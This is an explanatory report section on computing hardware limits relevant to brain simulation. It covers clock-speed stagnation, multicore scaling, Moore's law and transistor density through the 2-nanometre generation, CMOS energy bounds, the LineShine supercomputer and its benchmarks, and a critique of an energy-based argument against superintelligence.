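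The 6.2 GHz figure overstates the gain. Intel gives it as a maximum "turbo" speed, which the chip reaches only briefly, when few cores are busy and it is cool enough, whereas 3.8 GHz was the Pentium 4's normal speed. Intel's 2026 model peaks at the same 5.5 GHz as its predecessor, according to Club386's *Intel announces its "fastest gaming desktop processors ever"*, but has four more cores.

In *CPU clock speed*, Ertl compares the last and fastest chip of each manufacturing generation to show when the slowdown began. The top speed roughly doubled with each generation from 500 to 180 nanometres. For the Pentium 4, the move from 180 to 130 nanometres raised it by 73 per cent, the move to 90 nanometres by 10 per cent, and the move to 65 nanometres not at all.

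The National Research Council found that the overall performance of a single processor grew by more than 50 per cent a year for 16 years, or more than 600-fold in all, before slowing substantially. By the late 2010s, the gain on standard tests was only a few per cent a year. Part of the later improvement came from better compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions. Danowitz and colleagues cite one test program whose score rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware.

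### More cores, and software that has to use them

The power equation explains why two slower cores can be better than one fast one. A core's top speed is roughly proportional to its voltage, at least while the voltage is well above the threshold, so its power grows roughly as the cube of its speed. Running a core 20 per cent slower cuts its power roughly in half (0.8³ = 0.51). Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can together do 1.6 times as much work.

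Making a single core more complex also brought diminishing returns. A core's performance grows with the square root of its complexity, according to Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb supported by data from Danowitz and colleagues. Doubling the transistors in one core makes it about 1.4 times as fast, while adding a second core can double the work done if the program can use it.

Many programs could not use the extra cores. Sutter's "free lunch" was the speed that existing software had gained from each new processor without any changes. Faster clocks, more work per tick and larger caches had all helped programs that did one thing at a time, but extra cores do not. Even a program written for several cores loses time while they coordinate and wait for one another, so two 3 GHz cores do not equal one 6 GHz core. Sutter warned programmers that they would have to learn to divide up their programs'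 work to benefit from future processors, and that this was difficult.

He was right about clock speeds but too pessimistic about single-core performance. Of the three traditional sources of speed, he expected only larger caches to keep improving in the near term. Danowitz and colleagues found in 2012 that each new design still made single cores faster, even after adjusting for clock speed and cache size.

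The move to several cores was quick. Intel had finished its first production runs of dual-core processors by February 2005 (Intel, 2005), and Otellini expected more than 80 per cent of its server chips to have two or more cores by the end of 2006. Intel says the Core Ultra 7 270K Plus has 24 cores, including 16 smaller ones designed to save energy.

Designers also widened the vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. The Pentium 4 could process two 64-bit numbers this way, and many recent server processors handle eight. Brain simulators can use these units to update neurons in groups, because every neuron of the same type needs the same calculation. The units are less suited to delivering spikes to scattered synapses.

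A specialised circuit, which does only one kind of calculation, uses less energy per result than a general processor because it can leave out much of the machinery needed to fetch and schedule instructions. The National Research Council considered this a promising approach, but warned that designing, testing and manufacturing a new chip for each use would be expensive. Graphics processors, which have thousands of simple arithmetic units, and neuromorphic chips, which run networks of spiking neurons, are both examples of specialised circuits.

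### Dark silicon

Adding cores only postpones the power limit. Suppose the voltage and clock speed stay fixed. Each generation still has k² times as many transistors per unit of area, each with 1/k of the old capacitance, so the heat per unit of area grows by a factor of k, or 1.4. After four generations it has grown fourfold. If the first chip was already as hot as its cooling allowed, only a quarter of the new one can run at full speed at once, and engineers call the part that must stay switched off dark silicon.

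In practice, designers usually compromise between running a whole chip at full speed and switching parts of it off. They can run all the cores more slowly, run a few fast while the others idle, or give more of the area to cache, which switches less often than arithmetic circuits. Danowitz and colleagues noted that cores often reached their peak clock speeds only when the processor's other cores were idle. Dark silicon also makes specialised circuits more attractive, because a chip that cannot use all its transistors at once can reserve some for occasional jobs. Neuromorphic chips suit these conditions well, because most neurons are inactive at any given moment.

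Better cooling raises the limit. Water carries away 4,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air, according to the Simons Foundation, though water-cooled systems cost more and do more damage when they fail. The Core i9-14900KS has a base power of 150 watts, the amount Otellini had ruled out for a desktop processor, and can use considerably more at top speed. But cooling does not reduce a chip's electricity use, which becomes a serious cost in a machine with thousands of processors.

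### Faster logic without silicon

A different kind of switch might allow clock speeds to rise again. Replacing silicon with another material is not enough alone, because, as the National Research Council pointed out, many of the proposed successors also control electrons with an energy barrier and so face their own power limits. Tunnel transistors avoid the 60-millivolt limit because electrons pass through the barrier instead of over it, but they have generally carried too little current to switch fast. Cooling ordinary transistors with liquid nitrogen lowers the limit to about 15 millivolts, but the refrigeration uses energy.

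Superconducting logic offers a much larger gain in speed. It represents bits as tiny voltage pulses that pass through Josephson junctions, which are thin barriers between two superconductors. These junctions switch in a few trillionths of a second and use very little energy. In 2020 researchers in Japan reported a superconducting processor with a 32 GHz clock, about five times as fast as the best desktop chips. But it worked on only four bits at a time, and such circuits usually have to be kept at about four degrees above absolute zero. The largest superconducting chips have on the order of a million junctions, while an advanced silicon chip has tens of billions of transistors. By 2026 the technology had not replaced silicon in general-purpose computers. A brain simulation would also need hundreds of terabytes of memory for its synapses, and nobody has built a superconducting memory close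 to that size.

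## Transistor counts from 1965 to the 2-nanometre generation

Clock speeds stood still after 2004, but the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300. Nvidia's Blackwell, a graphics processor for AI data centres that came out in 2024, has 208 billion. That is 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years, as Moore's law predicts. But Nvidia reached this number partly by using far more silicon, and transistors now shrink much more slowly than they used to.

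### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made his first forecast, which was mainly about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that each component gets cheaper as more of them share one piece of silicon and one package. But a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, and beyond a certain size the wasted chips cost more than the extra components save. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore estimated that this number was doubling every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He based the forecast on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

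In 1965, Moore did not expect heat to be a problem, and one of his reasons was an early version of the scaling rule that Dennard worked out nine years later.

By 1975, Moore's forecast had come true. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) split the 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines had multiplied the number of components per unit of area by 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer designs, which wasted less space on insulation and wiring. Little wasted space remained, and Moore expected better designs to contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. People now call this revised forecast Moore's law.

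### Larger chips and more of them

The 4004 was built on a single piece of silicon, called a die, with an area of about 12 square millimetres. Blackwell has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. The additional area accounts for seven of the 26 doublings in transistor count. The other 19 came from increases in density, the number of transistors per unit of area, which therefore doubled only about every 2.7 years.

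A single die cannot get much larger. Chip makers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto silicon with light, and standard lithography machines can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time. To exceed that limit, designers join several dies in one package, as Nvidia did with Blackwell and its successor Rubin, which it unveiled in January 2026. Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) gives Rubin's transistor count as 336 billion, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each of its two dies at around 800 square millimetres.

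| Nvidia processor | Year | Dies | Transistors in the package | Transistors per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 80 billion | 80 billion |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 2 | 208 billion | 104 billion |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 336 billion | 168 billion |

Between the H100 and Rubin, the number of transistors per package doubled every 1.9 years, while the number per die doubled every 3.7 years. A second die in the package adds cores, but it costs about as much to make as the first and uses about as much power.

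Some published totals are much larger. Nvidia gives a total of six trillion transistors for its Vera Rubin "superchip", a board with two Rubin packages and a conventional processor. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's new six trillion transistor Vera Rubin superchip for AI* points out that this would take 30 dies of the largest possible size, even with a generous 200 billion transistors on each. The total probably includes the memory chips, which have about one transistor per bit. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) reports Nvidia's figure of 220 trillion for a full rack. Memory would also explain most of that total, since the rack's 72 Rubin processors account for only 24 trillion.

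The American company Cerebras makes larger chips by leaving the silicon wafer almost whole instead of cutting it into dies. Its 2024 chip, the WSE-3, has four trillion transistors on 46,225 square millimetres, fewer per square millimetre than Blackwell.

### How density still rises

The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about

w = k λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k depends on the manufacturing process and cannot go below 0.25. The best machines of the 2000s used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which limited them to lines of about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and lowers the limit to about 10. A newer "High-NA" machine lowers it to about 6. Intel plans to use High-NA machines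 for its 14A generation, while TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, has no plans for them through 2029. A TSMC executive, Kevin Zhang, called them "very, very expensive" in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

Engineers have also changed the transistor's shape. In older designs the gate lay on top of the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current, and in the FinFETs of the 2010s it covered three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor it surrounds the channel. The gate can then shut off the current more effectively, so engineers can make the channel shorter without letting too much current leak through. This design cannot get below the 60-millivolt limit, but it can stay close to it at smaller sizes.

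Chipmakers can also save space by moving the main power lines to the back of the wafer. Chips traditionally carry all their wires on the front, where power lines take up room that signal wires could use. Intel makes this change in its 18A generation, connecting the power lines to the transistors through tiny vertical channels. It says this can shrink a block of circuits by up to 11 per cent. TSMC plans to introduce its own version in 2027.

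Manufacturers can also stack components vertically. TSMC (2026) expects to stack dies from its A14 generation in 2029. Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* describes test circuits, built by TSMC researchers, in which the two transistors of a complementary pair, the basic unit of digital logic, sit one above the other instead of side by side. Stacking makes cooling harder, because two active layers produce up to twice the heat beneath the same surface.

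TSMC now makes packages that hold dies side by side and are 5.5 times as large as the exposure limit. In 2028 it plans to reach 14 times the limit, enough room for about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of memory.

### What "2 nanometres" means

Each generation's name looks like a measurement, such as "18A" for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nanometres. The names once gave the approximate length of a transistor's gate. Each new number was about 0.7 times the last, because shrinking a circuit's length and width by that factor halves its area. Manufacturers kept to this sequence even when they increased density in other ways, and the names stopped matching any particular feature.

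Neighbouring gates in the 3-nanometre generation are 48 nanometres apart, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). The lowest layer of wires in Intel's 18A has a spacing of 32 nanometres, slightly wider than the 30 nanometres of the previous generation. Intel increased density partly by reducing the height of its standard logic cells from 210 to 160 nanometres (Mujtaba, 2025, *Intel 18A Process Node*).

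In 2020 Ian Fisk wrote in the Simons Foundation article that features smaller than five nanometres would probably be impossible, because electrons would leak through such narrow gaps. Factories have since produced chips labelled "3-nanometre" and "2-nanometre", but these don't disprove his forecast, because their spacings are many times larger than the names suggest.

### Gains up to 2029

If the names were literal, moving from 3 to 2 nanometres would multiply density by 2.25. TSMC's N2 generation went into volume production in the last quarter of 2025, and the actual gain over the 3-nanometre process N3E was 15 per cent for a typical mixture of circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. The manufacturers state these gains for their current and planned processes:

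| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Gain in density |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | N3E | 15% (logic alone: up to 20%) |
| TSMC A16 | 2027 | N2P, a faster version of N2 | 7–10% |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | N2 | 20% (logic alone: 23%) |
| TSMC A13 | 2029 | A14 | 6% |
| TSMC A12 | 2029 | A16 | not stated |
| Intel 18A | in production by 2026 | Intel 3 | 30% |
| Intel 14A | 2028 | 18A | 30% |
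| Samsung SF2 | 2025 | SF3 | about 5% |
| Samsung SF1.4 | 2029 | – | not stated |

TrendForce (2025) reported Samsung's 5 per cent figure, which is a reduction in area, and SamMobile (2026) reported the date for SF1.4. *Intel details 14A performance and new 'Turbo Cells'* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) says Intel announced its figure for 14A in April 2025. The percentages do not show whose chips are densest, because each company measures from its own previous generation.

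Transistor density is not close to doubling every two years at either TSMC or Intel. TSMC's gains from N3E in late 2023 to A14 in 2028 multiply to 1.38, and at that rate density takes about ten years to double. Intel's two gains multiply to 1.69 over about four years, equivalent to doubling every five.

New generations also arrive less often. TSMC used to introduce one about every two years, but its first 2-nanometre chips came three years after its first 3-nanometre ones, and the A14 generation will follow about three years later. Between generations, TSMC releases improved versions of existing ones, such as N2U, which is due in 2028 and will increase logic density by only 2 to 3 per cent.

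Schedules for future processes can move in either direction. A16 has slipped from 2026 to 2027, although Zhang says that the process itself will be ready in 2026 and that the timing depends on customers. Intel has moved high-volume production of 14A forward from 2029 to 2028, according to Digital Citizen's *Intel Moves 14A High Volume Production Forward to 2028*. *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9* (Killian, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Intel released version 0.9 of the design kit, the rules and models customers need to design chips for the process.

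### Memory cells

Caches are made of SRAM, a type of memory that usually uses six transistors to store one bit. SRAM cells have shrunk even more slowly than logic. The smallest cell in TSMC's 5-nanometre generation of 2020 measured 0.021 square micrometres. It was the same size three years later in N3E, a 3-nanometre process, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022).

WikiChip Fuse illustrates the effect with a hypothetical chip that has 10 billion transistors, 40 per cent of them in SRAM. Made with TSMC's 16-nanometre process, the chip would measure 255 square millimetres, and memory would take up 17.6 per cent of the area. The chip would shrink to 56 square millimetres with the 5-nanometre process and to 44 with the 3-nanometre process, but the memory would take up 12.58 square millimetres in both, so its share would rise to nearly 30 per cent of the 3-nanometre chip.

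TSMC's N2 ended the standstill with an SRAM cell of 0.0175 square micrometres, as Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reports. This is 17 per cent smaller than the 2020 cell. Intel's 18A cell still measures 0.021 square micrometres, but IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) lists the same density, 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, for both companies' densest memory blocks.

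At that density, the 400 terabytes needed to store one four-byte weight per synapse in a human brain would take up 84 square metres of silicon, or about 105,000 dies of the largest size, holding only memory. Keeping every synapse on the processor chips would avoid slow access to separate memory, but it would require all of those chips, and at the pace of the past few years their number will not fall much.

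### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Moore's original argument depended on falling costs, and it is unclear whether the cost per transistor is still falling. The cost per transistor equals the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. Newer wafers cost more because they need more processing steps and more expensive machines, so density has to rise faster than wafer cost for each transistor to get cheaper.

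In 2014 Handel Jones, a semiconductor consultant, estimated that the cost of a logic gate had stopped falling after the 28-nanometre generation, which came out around 2011. The same year, Mark Bohr of Intel argued that Intel's transistors were still getting cheaper, because its 14-nanometre process fit enough additional transistors on each wafer to outweigh the wafer's higher cost. Both could have been right, since Jones was looking mainly at contract manufacturers and Bohr at Intel's own factories.

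That dispute was about generations that roughly doubled density. TSMC's move from N3E to N2 raises density by only 15 per cent, so the cost per transistor falls only if the cost of a wafer rises by less than that, assuming the same share of working chips. Outsiders cannot check this directly because TSMC does not publish its prices. But the smaller gain leaves much less room for higher wafer costs than a doubling did, which makes it harder to believe that transistors are still getting cheaper at close to the old rate.

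The price of computing can keep falling without cheaper transistors if designers get more arithmetic out of each one. They can do this by using specialised circuits or less precise numbers.

### Is Moore's law dead?

According to doc.surf's *Moore's law*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered Moore's law dead in September 2022, and Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, disagreed, but they were talking about different things. Huang was defending the prices of new graphics cards, and took the law to mean that performance for the same money would double every year and a half. Gelsinger was counting transistors in a package, and expected Intel to reach a trillion by 2030. At the end of 2023 he said the doubling time was closer to three years.

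The forecast for 2030 looks easy to meet by Gelsinger's measure. The package that TSMC plans for 2028 would hold 1.7 trillion transistors with ten dies as dense as Rubin's. But manufacturers can raise this count just by adding dies, so it is a poor guide to the cost or energy use of each transistor.

Engineers also disagree about whether Moore's law is over. Christian Jacobi, who is responsible for IBM's mainframe design, called Moore's law and Dennard scaling "essentially over" in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*. He wanted to add cores and functions to each chip without using much more energy, and smaller transistors no longer made that easy. Chris Mueth of Keysight, which makes electronic test equipment and design software, said in the same article, "I don't think we're dead yet". He was referring to how many functions designers can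 still fit into a product, though he also expected progress to level off eventually.

Intel's *Press Kit* adds to the usual definition by requiring that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit double "with minimal rise in cost". If an integrated circuit means a single die, the latest chips do not meet this definition, since the number on Nvidia's took 3.7 years to double. If it means a whole package, the number doubles fast enough, but a package with twice as much silicon is unlikely to cost only slightly more. Huang's definition is the most useful for brain simulation, because researchers have a budget for computing and do not care how many transistors it buys.

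### The limits of silicon

Even if manufacturers keep finding ways to fit in more transistors, the energy needed to switch them limits how many can work at once. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k_B T ln 2

of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Switching a logic gate in a present-day chip takes at least 10^−16 joules, about 35,000 times as much.

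Engineers cannot close this whole gap with ordinary circuits. If a bit were stored with so little energy, random heat would often flip it. A single operation also involves many transistors, and the chip has to charge the wires between them. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient silicon chips could become by adding up the energy used in transistors and wires:

E = N Q + N C L V²

N is the number of transistors switched per operation, with one wire charged for each, and Q is the heat per switch. C is the wire's capacitance per unit of length, L is its length and V the supply voltage. Nobody knows exactly how far engineers can reduce these quantities, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range:

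| Quantity | Most favourable | Least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch | 3 × 10^−20 joules | 10^−18 joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 picofarads | 2 picofarads |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

They give Landauer's bound as 4 × 10^−21 joules, which is k_B T without the factor ln 2. The omission hardly affects the result because their range for the heat per switch starts much higher than the bound. The wires turned out to be the tighter limit. Their capacitance per centimetre barely changes as chips shrink, and stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022.

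Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from these ranges and arrived at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Multiplying numbers with four times as many bits takes about 16 times the energy, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If the energy efficiency of graphics processors keeps doubling about every 2.7 years, it will reach the central estimate around 2043.

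The estimate covers digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each switch as heat. It excludes reversible circuits, which recover most of that energy and could in principle do better, though nobody has built a competitive processor from them. It also excludes chips that compute inside their memory, as some neuromorphic designs do.

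On the other hand, the estimate is optimistic for brain simulation because it bases its wire lengths on the arithmetic units and leaves out data transfers to and from separate memory. Ho and colleagues give about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from such memory and 0.15 picojoules for a whole 16-bit operation. With 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses every second, reading a four-byte weight for each spike would take 16 kilowatts, while performing one 16-bit operation for each would take 15 watts.

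More detailed models would need much more power for the arithmetic alone. Sandberg and Bostrom listed 10^22 FLOPS for simulating a human brain with ion channels and compartments. At the H100's efficiency, this would take 7 gigawatts, the output of several large nuclear reactors. A 207-fold improvement in efficiency would reduce this to 34 megawatts, roughly what El Capitan uses. Even with that improvement, their next level of detail, which adds the concentrations of small molecules and needs 10^25 FLOPS, would take 34 gigawatts.

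## LineShine and the growth of supercomputers by adding cores

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, topped the TOP500 list of the fastest computers in June and November 2026. It has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 GHz. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 GHz, so each LineShine core runs at less than half the clock speed of a desktop chip from 22 years earlier.

The TOP500 list ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a huge set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. LineShine sustained 2.198 exaflops, about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak, while drawing 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Solving n equations this way takes about ⅔n³ operations. LineShine solved 37,647,359 equations (Dongarra, 2026, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*), which took about 3.56 × 10^22 operations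 and four and a half hours.

LineShine is fast because it completes many operations on each clock tick. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, calculated from the published specifications that each core can complete 128 operations per tick. The Pentium 4 of 2004 could complete two. LineShine's peak speed is about 360 million times that of the Pentium 4. Wider arithmetic units contribute a factor of 64 and the number of cores a factor of 13.8 million, while its slower clock cuts the combined gain by more than half.

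### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that the part of a program that has to run in order limits what extra processors can do. His argument is now usually written as

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

where S is the speedup, N is the number of cores and s is the share of the one-core running time that goes on indivisible work. If s is 1 per cent, 1,000 cores make the program 91 times faster. All of LineShine's cores together would make it just under 100 times faster. To get even half of the ideal speedup from the whole machine, a program could spend only about one part in 14 million of its work on steps that cannot be divided.

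Amdahl's law describes strong scaling, in which cores are added to a problem of fixed size. In a brain simulation, the exchange of spikes acts much like the part of the work that can't be divided among cores. A message on LineShine takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop through the network, enough time for one core to complete about 210,000 operations.

John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories answered in 1988 that people with a larger computer usually give it a larger problem. If the divisible work grows with the machine and the indivisible work does not, the speedup is

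S = s + (1 − s) N

Here s is the share of the running time on the *parallel* machine spent on work that cannot be divided among cores. With s at 1 per cent and 1,000 cores, the speedup is 990. This is called weak scaling, and it lets a neuroscientist simulate nearly a thousand times as many neurons in the same time, but one simulated second still takes as long as before. The formula can also overstate the speedup for brain models, since communication time can grow as processors are added.

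One of LineShine's early users ran a drug-screening program on 12.45 million cores. Dongarra reports that it achieved 80.9 per cent of the ideal gain under weak scaling and 65.8 per cent under strong scaling. Such percentages normally compare a large run with a run on a smaller part of the same machine, not with a run on one core, so they are much easier to achieve than Amdahl's formula might suggest.

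### From teraflops to exaflops

The TOP500 project has published its list twice a year since 1993. These are the first machines it listed above a teraflops, a petaflops and an exaflops, followed by LineShine:

| Machine | List | HPL speed | Cores | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red (United States) | June 1997 | 1.07 teraflops | 7,264 | 0.2 GHz |
| Roadrunner (United States) | June 2008 | 1.03 petaflops | 122,400 | up to 3.2 GHz |
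| Frontier (United States) | June 2022 | 1.10 exaflops | 8,730,112 | 2 GHz |
| LineShine (China) | June 2026 | 2.20 exaflops | 13,789,440 | 1.55 GHz |

The first thousandfold increase took 11 years, or 13 months per doubling. The second took 14 years, or 17 months per doubling. Speed then doubled only once in the four years from Frontier to LineShine. Frontier's operators have since raised its score to 1.35 exaflops, so LineShine is now only 1.6 times as fast.

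Peak speed rose by a factor of 1.9 million from ASCI Red to LineShine. Faster clocks account for a factor of less than eight, and all of that gain came before Roadrunner. Core counts are only roughly comparable because, for machines with graphics processors, the list also counts those chips' larger processing blocks as cores (The Next Platform, 2025). LineShine has no graphics processors, only conventional processors with 304 cores each.

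The four-year doubling covers only machines whose owners submit results, and China's supercomputing centres largely stopped submitting after 2016. According to Lockwood, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told a conference in 2026 that Chinese centres on the list had become subject to American export restrictions. Lockwood also mentions a second Chinese exascale machine that is not in the top ten. The true record may therefore have risen earlier and more smoothly than the table suggests.

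The combined speed of all 500 machines has grown faster than the speed of the fastest one. Balci's *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* lists a total of 8.21 exaflops for June 2024, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists 18.74 for June 2026, which is a doubling every 20 months. But a brain simulation cannot make good use of this combined speed, because machines in different cities would have to exchange spikes thousands of times per simulated second.

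In November 2026 the TOP500 list gained only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, and the top ten did not change (TOP500, 2026). A year earlier it had gained 45. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the low turnover to AI data centres, which are buying much of the new hardware.

### AI data centres

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. The largest AI data centre operating that September, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, 22 times as much as LineShine draws.

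Few of these installations are on the list, though Microsoft's Eagle is in seventh place. Running the benchmark occupies a whole machine for hours, and a company that rents out its chips or trains its own models gains little from being ranked.

Their speeds are also hard to compare with LineShine's because AI companies mostly quote speeds for arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A circuit that multiplies shorter numbers is smaller and uses less energy, so a chip can hold many more of them. The 100,000 chips in the first Colossus have a combined 16-bit peak of about 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia lists a 64-bit peak of 67 teraflops for each chip, or 6.7 exaflops for the cluster, which is about two and a half times LineShine's peak. Comparing Colossus's 16-bit peak with LineShine's 64-bit peak would make Colossus look almost 40 times as fast.

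A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, measures how fast a machine runs with shorter numbers. It does most of the arithmetic at low precision and corrects the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit calculation. El Capitan, the American machine in second place on the main list, reaches 16.7 exaflops this way, and LineShine only 7.92. SoftBank's CHIE-4, a Japanese machine built from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, runs 24 times as fast as on the main benchmark and ranks seventh, up from 21st on the main list.

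Brain simulations can use low-precision numbers only with care. If a program stores a neuron's voltage in millivolts as a 16-bit floating-point number, neighbouring values near −65 millivolts are 0.0625 millivolts apart. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a voltage one millivolt from its target should move by about 0.01 millivolts in the next step. The computer rounds this change to zero, so the voltage never moves. Programmers can lessen the problem by storing the distance from the resting voltage, which is a smaller number, or avoid it by keeping voltages in 32 bits and using 16 bits only for synaptic weights.

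### Why HPL flatters

HPL suits modern processors because it uses each number many times. A set of n equations has n² coefficients, but solving it takes about ⅔n³ operations, so the processor can keep a block of coefficients on the chip and use it for many operations. LineShine depends on this reuse because each of its processors can perform 60.3 trillion operations a second, while its fast memory delivers only about half a trillion 64-bit numbers in that time. To run at full speed, the processor has to use each number it fetches about 120 times.

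HPCG, a companion benchmark, also solves linear equations, but nearly all the coefficients are zero and the program stores only the others. In each pass it uses a stored coefficient for only one multiplication and one addition. Doing two operations per number, instead of the 120 needed for peak speed, would limit LineShine to about 1.7 per cent of its peak even if the program fetched nothing else. The program also has to fetch the positions of the coefficients, and LineShine's score is 22 petaflops, which is 0.8 per cent of its peak and 1 per cent of its HPL speed.

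| Machine | HPL (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |

Fugaku, a Japanese machine, reached 16 petaflops on HPCG in November 2020. LineShine, which came more than five years later, is five times as fast on HPL but only 38 per cent faster on HPCG. At that rate, HPCG speed doubles about every 12 years.

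Delivering spikes resembles HPCG much more than HPL, because after using a synapse's weight, the program may not need it again for a second or more. The weights are also scattered in memory, which slows the hardware even more than HPCG's regular pattern does. HPCG is still a good guide to performance. Dongarra reports that a whole-brain simulation on LineShine ran at 24.4 petaflops, about 1 per cent of the peak of the processors it used.

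### Power and money

LineShine performs 52 billion operations per joule on HPL. Frontier was equally efficient when it first appeared in 2022, so LineShine needs twice the power to run twice as fast, 42.2 megawatts compared with 21.1. By contrast, efficiency improved about 120-fold in the 14 years between Roadrunner and Frontier.

LineShine is not the fairest measure of progress, because its designers could not buy the best American chips. El Capitan performs 61 billion operations per joule. The most efficient machine on the list, a small French one called KAIROS, performs 73 billion. The leader in June 2022 performed 63 billion, so the best efficiency rose by 17 per cent in four years. Chip makers now sell most of their fastest processors for AI and have more reason to improve 16-bit arithmetic than 64-bit.

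A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and LineShine uses as much power as two million brains. The brain computes more efficiently, but how much more depends on the estimate of its operations per second. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 gives 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, roughly a thousand times as many as LineShine performs. With the 10^18 that Sandberg and Bostrom listed for spiking neurons, the brain is about a million times as efficient as LineShine.

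The centre in Shenzhen has not published what LineShine cost. Lockwood puts it loosely at hundreds of millions of dollars, and machines of El Capitan's class typically cost about $600 million. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running LineShine continuously for a year would add $37 million for electricity. Simulating one hour of brain activity would require about $420,000 of electricity if the simulation occupied the whole machine and ran 100 times slower than real time.

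### Stiefel and Coggan's energy argument

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) argues that power consumption rules out an AI more intelligent than people, at least with present-day chips. The argument is based on a simulation by the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to model the mouse brain in great biological detail. The project simulated 10 million neurons on processors drawing 270 kilowatts. One second of activity took more than eight hours to simulate, about 30,000 times longer than in the animal.

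Stiefel and Coggan scale this up in three steps:

1. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, which raises the power to 2.7 gigawatts.
2. They divide by the 12 watts they allow for a real brain and conclude that the brain is 9 × 10^8 times more efficient.
3. They multiply by 30,000 to correct for the slow running, which gives a ratio of 2.7 × 10^13.

They then estimate the power of a superintelligence as

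E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

where E_brain is the brain's 12 watts, f is the efficiency ratio, G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the AI has to match, and s is how far it must surpass them. They set s to 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Surpassing one person would then take 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. To surpass all eight billion people, the AI would need eight billion times more.

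The second step has an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of the printed ratio. Correcting it lowers the figure for one person to about 200 times American capacity, which is still far out of reach.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that an intelligent machine must perform as much computation as a detailed brain simulation. Stiefel and Coggan state this as a premise and reject clever programming as a way round it. Sandberg had answered an earlier version of the argument in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016). He wrote that an AI designed from scratch could work directly with higher-level representations, and that its energy use might have little to do with the energy needed to simulate billions of neurons firing. Experience since then favours Sandberg, as AI systems now write software and prove theorems without simulating biological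 neurons, in data centres that use at most about a gigawatt.

Another reply is that chips will improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* relies on Ho and colleagues' estimate of a roughly 200-fold gain in efficiency, and adds that different technologies could exceed that.

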